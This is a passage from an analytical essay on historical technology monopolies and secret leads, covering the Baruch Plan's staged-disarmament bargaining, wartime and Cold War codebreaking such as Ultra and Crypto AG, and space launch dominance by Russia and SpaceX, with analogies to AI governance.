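Carrying out the deal in stages can lower this figure by reducing what the follower can lose at any one time. Suppose the two sides split the deal into five equal exchanges, a dishonest leader cheats in the first, and the follower then goes back to racing. The follower has lost 2 instead of 10.

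| Arrangement | Follower's loss if the leader cheats | Trust needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follower gives up everything before the leader disarms | 10 | 0.83 |
| Five equal exchanges | 2 | 0.50 |
| Ten equal exchanges | 1 | 0.33 |

The American plan divided the transition into stages of the kind in the top row. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end, so the follower could still lose nearly everything. This order protected the United States, which faced a similar risk because it would become the inferior side if it disarmed while the Soviets secretly built a bomb. Gromyko's proposed order would have moved the whole risk onto the Americans.

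Stages can also give the follower evidence of the leader's honesty, provided that the early steps require the leader to give up a lot. Suppose the follower initially thinks there is a 0.50 probability that the leader is honest, and that an honest leader would certainly take the first step. If only one dishonest leader in five would take it, seeing the leader do so raises that probability to 0.83. If nine in ten would, it rises only to 0.53. The early American steps were mostly disclosures of theoretical information, which a government that planned to keep its bombs could easily have made.

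Equal exchanges would have been hard to arrange in 1946, because the United States had about nine bombs and the Soviet Union had none. Smaller steps might not have reduced the follower's losses in proportion either. The United States would still have had a monopoly with three bombs left, and Soviet mines could not become secret again once a survey had found them. A country could also comply with every step until the last and then cheat.

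The trust needed also depends on how much Stalin valued having his own bomb. If he valued it at 1 instead of 0, the trust needed would rise to 0.92. If he valued it at 2 or more, no promise could have persuaded him, because racing would have been at least as good as a treaty that everyone kept. A better schedule could therefore have helped if Gromyko's remark expressed distrust, but not if it expressed a preference for being armed.

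Russell's proposal to threaten war was also, in effect, an attempt to make racing worse for the Soviets. If the danger of attack had lowered the value of racing to −4, they should have accepted the plan at a trust, p, of only 0.50. But a government that threatens to bomb its rival is harder to trust with the only bombs, so the threat could also have lowered p.

Part of this explanation appears in the 1946 typescript, in a later passage on ICAAD. According to that passage, other countries already had some protection because the only owner of the bomb was tired of war and not aggressive. Those countries would gain little from a limit on atomic weapons unless the United States cut, shared or handed over its own stockpile. The monopoly was therefore a poor bargaining chip, because although it was valuable to the United States, an offer to give it up someday was worth little to anyone else.

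### Lessons for other technologies

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the plan to learn how governments might control other powerful technologies, especially AI. They found that a radical idea can become official policy within months when a new invention is frightening and the world is unsettled. But the idea's supporters may want different things. Baruch's team backed international control only as long as the United States had to give up little, and dropped it when the Soviets refused the team's terms.

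Zaidi and Dafoe also found that much of American policy was improvised. Byrnes, Baruch and Truman each changed it for personal or domestic reasons, and many of the scientists who might have improved it were busy lobbying Congress for civilian control of atomic energy at home. Secrecy made the public debate worse, because many people believed the bomb had a single "secret" that the country could keep. Zaidi and Dafoe don't think better policymaking would have been enough, because any monitoring strict enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack.

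They warn that all of this comes from a single case and that AI differs from the bomb. Private companies develop AI, knowledge of it is widespread, outsiders would find it harder to monitor, and there may be no event like Hiroshima to persuade people of the danger.

In online discussions in 2026, people who worry about advanced AI have cited the Baruch Plan both as a model, because a government with a lead of several years proposed putting its most powerful technology under international authority, and as a warning, because the Soviet Union turned the proposal down. Some add the example of Ukraine, which gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances that did not protect it. Those who treat the plan as a model tend to overlook that the United States would have kept its bombs until the plan's final stage.

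A sole emulation project that offered to share control would face the same calculation. It could hand over its computers in small batches that a rival could count, which would make equal exchanges easier than they were with nine bombs. But the project could not easily prove that it had kept no copy of its emulations, and with one hidden copy and enough new chips it could rebuild its whole workforce.

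## How long did secret leads in cryptography last, and what were they used for?

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, a secret setting that the sender and receiver share. A government usually can't tell when someone else has learned to read its messages, so codebreakers can hide their lead, whereas the Soviets knew after Hiroshima that they were behind in nuclear weapons.

Four such leads are now well documented:

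| What was held | Holder | Period of the lead | When the public learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ability to read German Enigma messages | Britain, later with the United States | 1940 to 1945 | 1973–74 |
| Control of a firm that sold weakened cipher machines | The CIA and, until 1993, German intelligence | 1970 to 2018 at the latest | 2020 |
| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency | 1970 to 1976 | 1997 |
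| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the National Security Agency (NSA), its American counterpart | 1974 or earlier to 1990 | Early 1990s |

### Reading Enigma

Germany's armed forces enciphered much of their radio traffic on a machine called Enigma. Its rotors turned as the operator typed, so the same letter came out differently each time, and operators changed the settings daily. Polish codebreakers solved the machine before the war. By 1937 they could read about three-quarters of its messages, according to Deutsch's *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret*. German changes shut them out in 1938, and the Poles passed what they knew to the French and the British.

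British codebreakers at Bletchley Park produced the intelligence that became known as Ultra. They read some German messages regularly from spring 1940. But Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, dates Ultra's first real contribution to spring 1941, because the British at first lacked the expertise and secure procedures to use it. Deutsch thought Ultra might have helped to win the Battle of Britain in 1940. Hinsley, who wrote the official history from records that Deutsch had not seen, found no basis for that claim.

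Ultra mattered most at sea. In May 1941 the British captured lists of settings and an intact machine from a German weather ship and a submarine. From June they could read the German navy's messages and steer convoys around the submarines. Sinkings fell from 282,000 tons of shipping a month to 120,000 in the second half of the year, and Hinsley cites a calculation that this saved about 350 ships. Bletchley lost the submarines' messages at the end of January 1942 and could not read their new key until December. When the submarines returned to the convoy routes that autumn, Allied losses rose steeply.

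While Britain was reading German messages, the Germans had a secret lead of their own. From January to June 1942 they read the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo, which helped General Rommel against the British in North Africa.

Hinsley concluded that Ultra shortened the war but did not win it. A memoir published by the British Academy gives his estimate as at least one year and perhaps two. He reasoned that without Ultra, Rommel would have taken Egypt and German submarines would have delayed the Normandy landings, perhaps until 1946. He admitted this was speculation, but the convoy figures make some delay plausible.

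### The price of protecting Ultra

If the Germans had noticed that British ships and aircraft kept finding their targets, they might have changed their ciphers. USCIB's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a report for the board that supervised American codebreaking after the war, reprints the War Department's rules of March 1944. A commander could not attack a particular ship or base revealed by Ultra without also sending reconnaissance. Orders to units that had not been told about Ultra could not give the exact time or place of an enemy operation. Pilots could be told only details that a reconnaissance flight might have discovered. A "momentary tactical advantage" did not justify any risk to the source.

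The reasoning fits in one line. Let b be the gain from acting on a message, q the chance that the action exposes the source, and V the value of everything the source would still provide. The commander should act only if

b > q · V

Suppose that reading the enemy's messages will save another 200 ships before the war ends, and that today's message would let an aircraft sink one enemy ship. If an unexplained attack has a 2% chance of exposing the source, the expected loss is four ships, so the commander should let the target go. If the enemy crew first sees a reconnaissance plane overhead, the chance might fall to 0.2% and the expected loss to 0.4 ships, which makes the attack worthwhile.

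The disguises often worked. The US Navy gave its commanders in the Atlantic the positions of German submarines as if direction-finding stations had located them. According to USCIB, the Germans concluded that the Allies had some new long-range detection device. American submarine captains in the Pacific received information mixed with slang to hide its source.

But disguised information is easier to ignore. Early in the war the British presented their best decrypts as reports from secret agents, and some recipients threw them away as "the worthless product of untrustworthy scoundrels". In 1944 and 1945 a French army served under an American headquarters that received Ultra. The Americans, who could not reveal their source, put the enemy facing the French at a quarter of French strength. The French believed it was four times as large and protested for about six months.

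Secrecy had done more harm to the United States before it entered the war. American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, a congressional committee found that officials had cared more about hiding this ability than about using the messages, and had left many policymakers in Washington uninformed.

USCIB judged that the later rules had allowed the greatest possible use of the intelligence. This judgment is hard to check, because USCIB's members were responsible for protecting the intelligence and attacks that were never ordered leave few records.

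Churchill did not let German bombers destroy Coventry in November 1940 to protect Ultra, though this is the most famous loss attributed to keeping the secret. *Myth* (McIver, 2002) traces the story to books of the 1970s. Churchill's official biographer, Gilbert (2008), checked it against Air Ministry papers. The decrypts gave the code name of a large raid, Moonlight Sonata, but no target. Air intelligence listed five likely targets, all in London or the south-east. A captured pilot had mentioned Coventry and Birmingham, but the analysts doubted him because they had newer information pointing to London.

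Churchill turned back from a weekend in the country because he expected a German air raid on London. Once German radio beams showed the target was Coventry, the Air Ministry sent bombers to attack the German airfields, put fighters over the city and called in fire engines from nearby towns. The raid still killed 507 civilians.

The thousands of people who had worked at Bletchley kept its codebreaking secret for almost 30 years after the war. Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer, published an account in 1973 that few English speakers noticed. A book by Frederick Winterbotham, a former British air force officer, caused a sensation the next year. The secret was no longer useful against Germany after the war, but other governments had gone on using cipher machines that Britain and the United States could read.

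### Selling weak machines

Many of those machines came from Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer who founded the Swiss firm Crypto AG. During the war the US Army had used about 140,000 machines of his design. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, his postwar models worried the Americans because their codebreakers had no way to solve the new CX-52. In January 1950 William Friedman, a leading American cryptographer and Hagelin's friend, proposed that, for $700,000, Hagelin sell strong machines only where the CIA allowed it and sell machines whose messages the Americans could read everywhere else.

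Friedman's superiors rejected the plan because they did not trust Hagelin, but he acted as though they had accepted it and sent them customer lists and a prototype. An unwritten agreement followed, but unsold machines piled up, and in 1957 he secretly sold 347 of them to countries on the forbidden list. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the whole company through a front, with each taking half.

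The owners could now design the weakness themselves. Crypto AG made secure machines for some governments and breakable ones for others. The Washington Post, which helped expose the operation, reported that a breakable machine's output looked random to the buyer but repeated at intervals short enough for the NSA to find the pattern. Most of the firm's staff did not know who owned it.

DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) reports that more than 120 countries bought the machines, while University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon* puts the number at more than 60. Both lists include Iran and several other important targets. The machines also made money, with sales of about $19 million in 1975. According to DW, BND officers handed the CIA its share of the money in cash in underground garages.

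The two services used their access to give Britain Argentine messages during the Falklands War of 1982. The Vatican also used Crypto machines, so when American forces invaded Panama in 1989, officials knew that its ruler, Manuel Noriega, was hiding in the Vatican's embassy. The services also learned of torture and killings by South American dictatorships. DW could not establish whether they told their governments.

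The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines, so the operation gave its American owner little direct access to the two rivals that mattered most to it. Dover and Aldrich, in *Cryptography and the Global South*, argue that poorer countries were a much larger battleground for Cold War intelligence than people had realised. Crypto AG fits that argument, since its best targets were governments that wanted good ciphers but could neither make their own nor judge the ones they bought.

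American leaders did not always protect this source as carefully as the wartime rules had protected Ultra. After a bomb exploded in a West Berlin nightclub in 1986, President Reagan announced that he had irrefutable proof of Libyan responsibility. The proof came from messages of the Libyan embassy in East Berlin, and the announcement gave every other customer a reason to wonder whether its own machines were secure.

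In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, for spying and held him for almost a year, although he knew nothing of the operation. His arrest made exposure more likely, and the German government pressed the BND to leave. The BND sold its half to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA continued alone until it dissolved the firm in 2018. By then Crypto AG was no longer a market leader, and American agencies had other ways into digital communications. Journalists published the story in February 2020, after obtaining an internal CIA history and German documents.

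Agencies besides the CIA and the BND read the messages. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) shows that Swiss intelligence learned of the company's ownership in autumn 1993 and later read messages sent with the weak devices, with American consent. Denmark, Sweden, France and the Netherlands had also exchanged details of the weakened algorithms with Germany, in an alliance that began in 1976. None of these countries had a reason to warn the customers.

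Within the Swiss government, too, few people knew the secret: the head of the foreign intelligence service and at most two colleagues. When Swiss police investigated the firm's ownership in 1994 and 1995, the service did not tell them, and the police gave up without learning who owned it. The investigators believed that Crypto AG had never sold weak machines to Swiss authorities, who could inspect and influence the designs because the firm was Swiss.

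### A discovery that GCHQ hardly used

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, usually by courier. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ wrote a secret report arguing that this was unnecessary. With public-key cryptography, the receiver could publish one key, which anyone could use to lock a message, and keep the unlocking key private.

Ellis had no practical method. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found one based on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Here is his method with tiny numbers:

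1. The receiver picks the primes 3 and 11, keeps them secret and publishes their product, 33.
2. To send the number 4, the sender raises 4 to the power 33, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 31.
3. The receiver uses the two primes to work out that the power 7 reverses this step. Dividing 31⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message.

The number 33 is easy to factor, but real keys use primes hundreds of digits long. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a related way for two people to agree on a key over a line that others can hear.

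GCHQ shared the work with the NSA, but neither agency is known to have put it into service before outsiders discovered it too. Computers of the time made the calculations slow and expensive, and GCHQ's customers already had couriers. Williamson wrote in 1976 that he had come to doubt the whole theory because nobody could prove it was secure.

In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography and a method of key agreement like Williamson's. A year later, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had developed a cipher almost identical to Cocks's. GCHQ's lead was nearly seven years for the idea, about three and a half for a working cipher and about two for key agreement. GCHQ did not reveal its work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. *Historical Analogues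 That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) still credits the invention only to academics funded by the US National Science Foundation.

Public-key cryptography is most useful to large numbers of strangers, such as online shops and their customers. GCHQ had a real lead, but it was of little use to a small group of officials who could send keys by courier. GCHQ could have gained the wider benefit only by publishing the method, which would also have given foreign governments better ciphers.

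### A secret attack and the standard that resisted it

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the early 1970s, and the American government adopted it in 1977 for banks and unclassified government data. DES scrambles 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds. Each round combines half of the block with part of the key and passes the result through eight small tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four.

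In 1974 IBM's designers discovered an attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, on ciphers of this kind. The attacker gets the victim's machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in the same few bits. Adding the key flips the same bits in both messages, so it leaves the difference unchanged. The S-boxes change the difference, but they produce some output differences more often than others. For one input difference in the first S-box, a particular output difference appears for 16 of the 64 possible inputs, when an even spread would give four.

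The attacker follows the likeliest differences from round to round. When a pair comes out with the predicted difference near the end, it gives away information about the key. The best published pattern for DES covers two rounds and has to get through three S-boxes, with a probability of

14/64 × 8/64 × 10/64 ≈ 1/234

To get through 12 rounds, the pattern must work six times in a row, which happens about once in 160 trillion (234⁶) tries. For the full attack, the victim would have to encrypt about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, roughly a petabyte of data, under one key, which almost no victim would do.

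IBM had made the attack this hard on purpose. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, published the design rules in 1994. For example, no output difference could appear for more than 16 of an S-box's 64 inputs, and a repeating pattern like the one above had to involve at least three neighbouring boxes. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who rediscovered the attack in Israel and published it from 1990, calculated that with random S-boxes it would need only about two million (2²¹) messages.

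Coppersmith confirmed that the NSA had asked IBM to keep the design rules secret because anyone who read them could have worked out the attack and used it against other ciphers. The attack would have been very effective. Biham and Shamir later used it to break the first version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher from the 1980s, with only eight chosen messages. It is not publicly known whether the NSA used the attack against foreign ciphers in those 16 years.

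The secrecy created distrust at home. Outside experts could see that the S-boxes were not random, and because nobody would explain them, many suspected a hidden weakness. They were right to worry about the key, which the NSA had persuaded IBM to keep to 56 bits. In 1998 a civil liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days by trying keys one after another. The NSA had helped protect DES against a clever attack but left it open to this kind of search, which favored an agency with a large budget.

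The designers of DES probably did not know about linear cryptanalysis, because the cipher's S-boxes resist it much less well than they resist differential cryptanalysis. Mitsuru Matsui, a Japanese cryptographer, published the attack in 1993. It needs about 2⁴³ messages, which the attacker does not have to choose.

### Export controls

The NSA also openly tried to slow the spread of strong encryption. Vermeer recounts that it asked the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research, failed, and then turned to arms export rules. After the secretary of an engineering society was warned that a planned symposium would break those rules, the press accused the NSA of harassing scientists and Congress held hearings.

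From 1979 the NSA took a more cooperative approach, which worked for a while. It met academics to discuss its concerns, and they agreed on limited security reviews of new research. But the government kept treating encryption products as munitions for the next two decades, while banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on them. Companies could export strong products only under certain conditions, such as keeping a spare key for the authorities. Many sold a weak version abroad instead, often with 40-bit keys, which are 65,536 times quicker to search than the 56-bit keys of DES.

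In 1996 the National Academies concluded in a report that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Court cases and new legislation weakened the controls on encryption, and the government dismantled most of them within a few years.

Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption, but that the users who most worried the NSA could get it anyway. The method was already in print, and foreign firms could sell products that American firms could not. Some evidence suggests that American software companies lost sales as a result. The weak "export-grade" ciphers stayed in technical standards for years after the controls ended. In 2015, researchers were still finding security holes that came from these ciphers, and in 2023 they found a related one in a radio system that police and emergency services use.

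Export controls on encryption were a weaker barrier than the restrictions on uranium, which had forced the Soviets to mine low-grade ore at huge expense. A foreign programmer who wanted strong encryption needed only a published paper and a computer. Foreigners could also tell from the controls that strong encryption was worth having, whereas Crypto AG's customers thought they already had it.

### Why some secrets lasted longer

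The Enigma and Crypto AG secrets were weaknesses in particular machines. Only the users had a strong reason to look for these weaknesses, and they trusted the machines. The outsiders who found out about Crypto AG, such as the Swiss, preferred to join in. The victims did not know they were behind, so, unlike Stalin with the bomb, they did not spend more on ciphers to catch up.

Public-key cryptography and differential cryptanalysis are general methods that anyone working on the same problems could find. The academics who found them were not competing with GCHQ or the NSA, and most did not know that anyone was ahead of them. These leads lasted two to 16 years and ended without espionage or leaks. Open research on cryptography was tiny in 1970 and grew quickly afterwards, so the same discoveries would probably have stayed secret for less time if the agencies had made them later.

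Secrecy also rules out some uses of a lead, because nobody can threaten a rival with an ability that must stay hidden. The United States could try to frighten the Soviets with its bombs because they knew it had them. Using a secret ability also risks exposing it, since every success that has no other explanation is a clue. A project with secretly emulated engineers would give rivals such a clue whenever it sold work that its known staff could not have produced.

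### Do AI systems shorten such leads?

Software flaws are the closest modern equivalent to a secret weakness in a cipher machine. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 secretly held flaws for RAND in 2017 and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a collection each year. At that rate, half would still be secret after almost 12 years. If AI tools raised the rate to 50% a year, that time would fall to one year.

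There are signs that AI is making secret leads harder to keep. In July 2025 Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that until then only attackers had known about. Intelligence about the attackers had helped guide the search, so the discovery was not wholly independent. AI systems have since become much better at finding such flaws. They also now do research mathematics, which makes another 16-year lead like the one in differential cryptanalysis less likely.

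The same tools help those who want to keep flaws secret. An agency or company with a better private model can find new flaws before anyone else, so secret leads may become more common even as each gets shorter. Finding a flaw ends the lead only if users install the repair. Most of Crypto AG's customers could not have checked the algorithm in their machines, and a buyer of sealed equipment today may be no better able to do so.

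## How have states and companies used monopolies on space launch?

Launch monopolies differ from the atomic and codebreaking ones because the holder can sell the use of its technology. The owner of the only rocket on a route can charge to carry other people's satellites and astronauts, just as an emulation project could sell the work of its copies. Countries do not rent out atomic bombs, and a codebreaker who sold decrypts widely would soon lose the source.

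The first leads in space were short. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, and the United States launched Explorer 1 less than four months later. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, and John Glenn did so ten months later, in February 1962. Both countries were already building long-range missiles, which need fairly small changes to reach orbit. The Soviet lead in lifting power lasted longer, until 1964. Sputnik weighed 84 kilograms, while Explorer 1 weighed 14. These leads brought the Soviet Union prestige but few customers, because hardly anyone else had a satellite to launch.

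### America's terms for European satellites

Communications satellites created the first customers for space launch. Most of these satellites use geostationary orbit, where a satellite circles as fast as the Earth turns and so stays above one spot. An American satellite reached this orbit in 1963. According to AAAR (2014), a French history of the period, the United States used its technical lead to propose an international organisation for satellite communications. This became Intelsat, a consortium that set out in 1964 to run a single global network.

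France and West Germany joined Intelsat, but in 1967 they also agreed to build two satellites of their own, called Symphonie. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), the two governments wanted to catch up with the American aerospace industry and win more of Intelsat's equipment contracts. France also hoped to carry telephone calls and television for French-speaking Africa.

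American officials worried that Symphonie would take customers from Intelsat, which had to cover its own costs while Symphonie had government subsidies. They had also feared radio interference between the two systems, but experience showed that engineers could probably avoid it.

Symphonie was meant to fly on Europa II, a rocket with British, French and German stages. The previous version, Europa I, had never put a payload into orbit. Europa II could lift so little that Symphonie's designers had to drop one of the three transmitting antennas. Europa II failed minutes into its only flight, in November 1971, and the European governments cancelled it in 1973.

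France and West Germany then turned to the United States, the only practical supplier of launches to geostationary orbit. The Americans agreed to launch the two Symphonie satellites on condition that their owners used them for experiments and did not sell services in competition with Intelsat. An American Delta rocket launched the first in December 1974, and the second followed in August 1975. ArianeGroup's *Symphonie 1* still lists the first satellite as "experimental".

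American officials closely tied launch assistance to protecting Intelsat. When Canada wanted a launch for a domestic satellite, one official warned in a memo, now in the National Archives, that if the French thought Canada's system would be wholly independent of Intelsat, there would be "no way to deny them launch assistance" for a European system. The official therefore wanted Canada to coordinate its plans with Intelsat. The United States had to keep its terms consistent because each customer could see what the others got.

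The terms, which banned all commercial use, were much stricter than the rule that Intelsat's members were adopting for themselves. By late 1970 the members had accepted in principle that regional networks could exist if they were technically compatible and did Intelsat no "significant economic harm".

In July 1973 European governments agreed to pay for a new rocket, Ariane, under French leadership. It first flew on 24 December 1979. The Symphonie terms, often credited with creating Ariane, were only part of the cause. They helped France persuade partners who thought it cheaper to buy American launches, but Europe had been trying to build a launcher since the early 1960s, before anyone had planned Symphonie, and France would probably have wanted one anyway.

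The United States protected Intelsat for a few years and lost much of the launch market. Intelsat became one of Ariane's best customers. By 2007, Arianespace, the company that sells Ariane flights, had launched 38 Intelsat satellites, including more than 60% of the Intelsat satellites then in service. The US government had helped Ariane by moving most commercial satellites onto the Space Shuttle and then taking them off after the *Challenger* disaster of 1986.

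A history from the European Space Agency quotes Kenneth Pedersen, a former NASA director of international affairs, as saying in 1983 that space cooperation "is not a charitable enterprise". American officials had good reasons to protect Intelsat, but they may have been wrong to treat Europe's dependence on American rockets as permanent.

### Russia's price for a seat

After NASA retired the Shuttle in July 2011, the Russian Soyuz was the only spacecraft that could take people to the International Space Station until SpaceX's Dragon capsule carried two astronauts there in May 2020. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019) gives most of the prices below. The lowest price comes from Business Insider's *Here's how much it now costs for American astronauts to ride* (2016).

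| Soyuz seats | Price per round trip |
| --- | --- |
| 2007 and 2008 | $21.8 million |
| Average of the 70 seats for 2006 to 2020 | $55.4 million |
| Five seats that NASA bought through Boeing from 2017 | $74.7 million |
| Average of the 12 seats after 2017 | $79.7 million |
| The most expensive seat | About $86 million |

The price of a Soyuz seat roughly quadrupled, while American consumer prices rose by a little over a quarter. Business Insider reports that Russia raised the price sharply after the Shuttle retired, although the basic design of the Soyuz had hardly changed. Russia's costs are not public, so nobody can say exactly how much of the increase was profit.

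Russia never withheld a seat for political reasons. In 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea, the deputy prime minister Dmitry Rogozin suggested that NASA send its astronauts up by trampoline, but the flights continued. NASA's payments, which totaled $3.9 billion, were valuable to the Russian space agency, Roscosmos. The two countries also ran the station together. The American side supplied most of the station's electricity, and the Russian side had the engines that kept it in orbit, so refusing to fly NASA's astronauts would have endangered a station that Russia's own cosmonauts used.

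Roscosmos behaved differently when it shared nothing with the customer. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Roscosmos refused to launch 36 satellites for OneWeb, an internet company partly owned by the British government, unless Britain sold its stake and OneWeb guaranteed that its satellites would have no military use. OneWeb refused, and Russia kept the satellites.

Much of what Russia gained from its Soyuz monopoly came from American delays. In 2010, before the Shuttle's last flight, NASA began paying American companies to develop an alternative, which it hoped to have by 2015. Congress provided less money than NASA requested in the first three years, so the target moved to 2017. Problems with parachutes, propulsion and escape systems also caused delays. According to a 2016 audit described in Business Insider's *Russia is squeezing NASA for more than $3.3 billion*,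 meeting the 2015 target would have saved close to $1 billion in Soyuz seats for 2017 and 2018 alone.

The last year of NASA's reliance on Soyuz was the most awkward. Russia had not cut NASA off, but Roscosmos knew NASA was trying to replace Soyuz, expected it to leave, and planned to halve its own crew flights from 2020. A new Soyuz took three years to build, and the legal waiver that let NASA pay Russia was about to expire. The inspector general's office warned that the number of astronauts on the American side of the station could fall from three to one, which would leave little time for research.

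NASA awarded $8.5 billion for an alternative to Soyuz, which covered development and flights for at least 48 astronauts. At $86 million each, 48 Soyuz seats would have cost $4.1 billion, so NASA paid about $4.4 billion extra to be independent of Russia. The space station cost $3 billion to $4 billion a year to run, so the extra money was worth it if NASA would otherwise have lost more than about 15 months of use. That looks worthwhile given relations with Russia after 2022, though NASA also wanted to support American companies.

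NASA hired two companies so that it would not depend on a single provider again. *Here's How Much NASA Is Paying Per Seat on SpaceX's Crew Dragon* reports estimates of $55 million for a seat on Dragon and $90 million for one on Boeing's Starliner. The Starliner price was higher than what Russia charged. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, SpaceX was certified in 2020 and had flown 12 crewed missions while Boeing was still waiting for certification. NASA then depended on SpaceX instead of Russia, though it could still swap seats with Roscosmos.

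### How dominant is SpaceX?

SpaceX won its position by making launches cheap. Its prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), cites a NASA estimate that the first Falcon 9, in 2010, cut the cost of reaching orbit to about $2,700 a kilogram, from a historical average of $18,500. In December 2015, SpaceX landed a Falcon 9's booster, the lower part of the rocket, so that it could fly again. The prospectus claims that this gave the company a lead of at least ten years. That is about right for landing a booster, since Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, first did so after an orbital launch in November 2025. SpaceX is still well ahead in reusing boosters frequently.

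Kadoa's *SpaceX has launched more mass than the rest of the world combined* (2026), which uses the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's catalogue of space objects, allows several measures of SpaceX's share:

| Measure | SpaceX's share |
| --- | --- |
| Mass sent to orbit in 2025 | 81% |
| Mass sent to orbit from January to mid-November 2026 | About 77% |
| Mass sent to orbit in 2025, without SpaceX's own Starlink satellites | About 41% |
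| All mass sent to orbit since 1957 | 19% |

SpaceX carried 2,330 tonnes in 2025, more than all Chinese rockets have carried in their history. *Launch monster* (Wall, 2026) reports that SpaceX has launched more satellites than everyone else combined. But most of these belong to its own internet network, Starlink. When SpaceX launches its own satellites, it doesn't take business from other rocket companies or make customers dependent on it. The catalogue's masses are also estimates, and they understate the capability of rockets that fly to high orbits, where the same rocket can lift only about half as much.

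SpaceX is therefore better described as dominant than as a monopoly in most of what it does. It made about 85% of American launches in 2025 and nearly twice as many launches as China, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9 rockets into orbit in 2025* (2026). But only 42 of the 165 flights were for outside customers, according to *SpaceX files for the largest IPO*, from the newsletter longyield. China launched roughly twice that many rockets. It also has its own crewed spacecraft and space station, so it does not depend on SpaceX.

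"Monopoly" does fit narrower services, such as carrying astronauts. SpaceX's Dragon is the only American spacecraft certified to carry them. After a launch damaged Russia's crew launch pad in November 2025, Dragon was for some months the only way to send new crews to the International Space Station.

### How SpaceX has used its position

Unlike Russia, SpaceX has not raised its prices much. A Falcon 9 launch had a list price of $62 million in 2018 and now starts at $74 million, a smaller rise than general inflation. SpaceX earns far more by using the rockets itself for Starlink, which made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025. The launch business took in only about $4.1 billion and lost money, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX’s Money-Losing Rockets Are Biggest Asset in AI Dream* (2026). It would have made about $2.3 billion if SpaceX had not charged it $3 billion for developing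 Starship, a much larger rocket.

SpaceX also launches satellites for Starlink's competitors. It took over some of OneWeb's launches after Russia refused them, and in 2025 it launched satellites for Amazon's internet network. If SpaceX had turned these competitors away, it might have faced lawsuits or an investigation, and it warns investors in its prospectus that its position in launch could draw scrutiny under competition law. It also had less reason to turn them away because they paid for the launches and neither was close to matching Starlink.

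This openness may be ending because SpaceX plans to replace the Falcon 9 with Starship. Foust (2026) reports in *Coming to terms with the end of the Falcon 9* that executives at a September conference in Paris said privately that it was now effectively impossible to buy a Falcon 9 for a commercial mission. SpaceX had made no formal announcement. The two main American alternatives, Blue Origin's New Glenn and United Launch Alliance's Vulcan, were both out of service at the time.

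The launch shortage has spread through the satellite industry. In July, *Every Constellation Is Now a Starship Derivative* (Canales, 2026) called launch the industry's scarcest input. *A Second LEO Network Has Paying Customers and a Launch Problem* (SatNews, 2026) describes a competing low-orbit network that has customers but too few rockets. Some buyers are already turning to other launch providers. The head of Avio, an Italian rocket maker, said more customers turned away by SpaceX were coming to Avio (Parsonson, 2026, *Avio CEO Reports Influx of Customers Turned Away by SpaceX*). In November, Google chose New Glenn for a satellite launch in 2029.

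SpaceX's prospectus suggests that the company may keep more launch capacity for itself in future. The company plans to put AI data centres in orbit and says it may give its own payloads priority over additional American government contracts and other customers. That would differ from Russia's use of its monopoly to charge high prices, because even customers who could afford such prices would be unable to buy a launch if SpaceX preferred to use the rocket itself.

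### Dragon and Starlink as political tools

The American government depends on SpaceX for more than launches. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) describes Starshield, a military version of Starlink that can track targets and give early warning of missiles. SpaceX is becoming less dependent on the government, which supplied 25.2% of its revenue in 2023 and 20.9% in 2025. 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026) treats the 2025 share as a weakness of the company, but NASA still has no other American spacecraft for its astronauts.

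Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, controls 85% of its votes, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. He tested this relationship on 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump. Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately. He withdrew the threat a few hours later, after a stranger on his social network X advised him to calm down.

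No flight was lost, but the episode showed that one person could threaten NASA's access to its own station in a single post. Russia, a rival state, had never made such a direct threat during its monopoly. The government's threat was not very credible either. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials later reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that they could not cancel most of them because the Defense Department and NASA needed the services.

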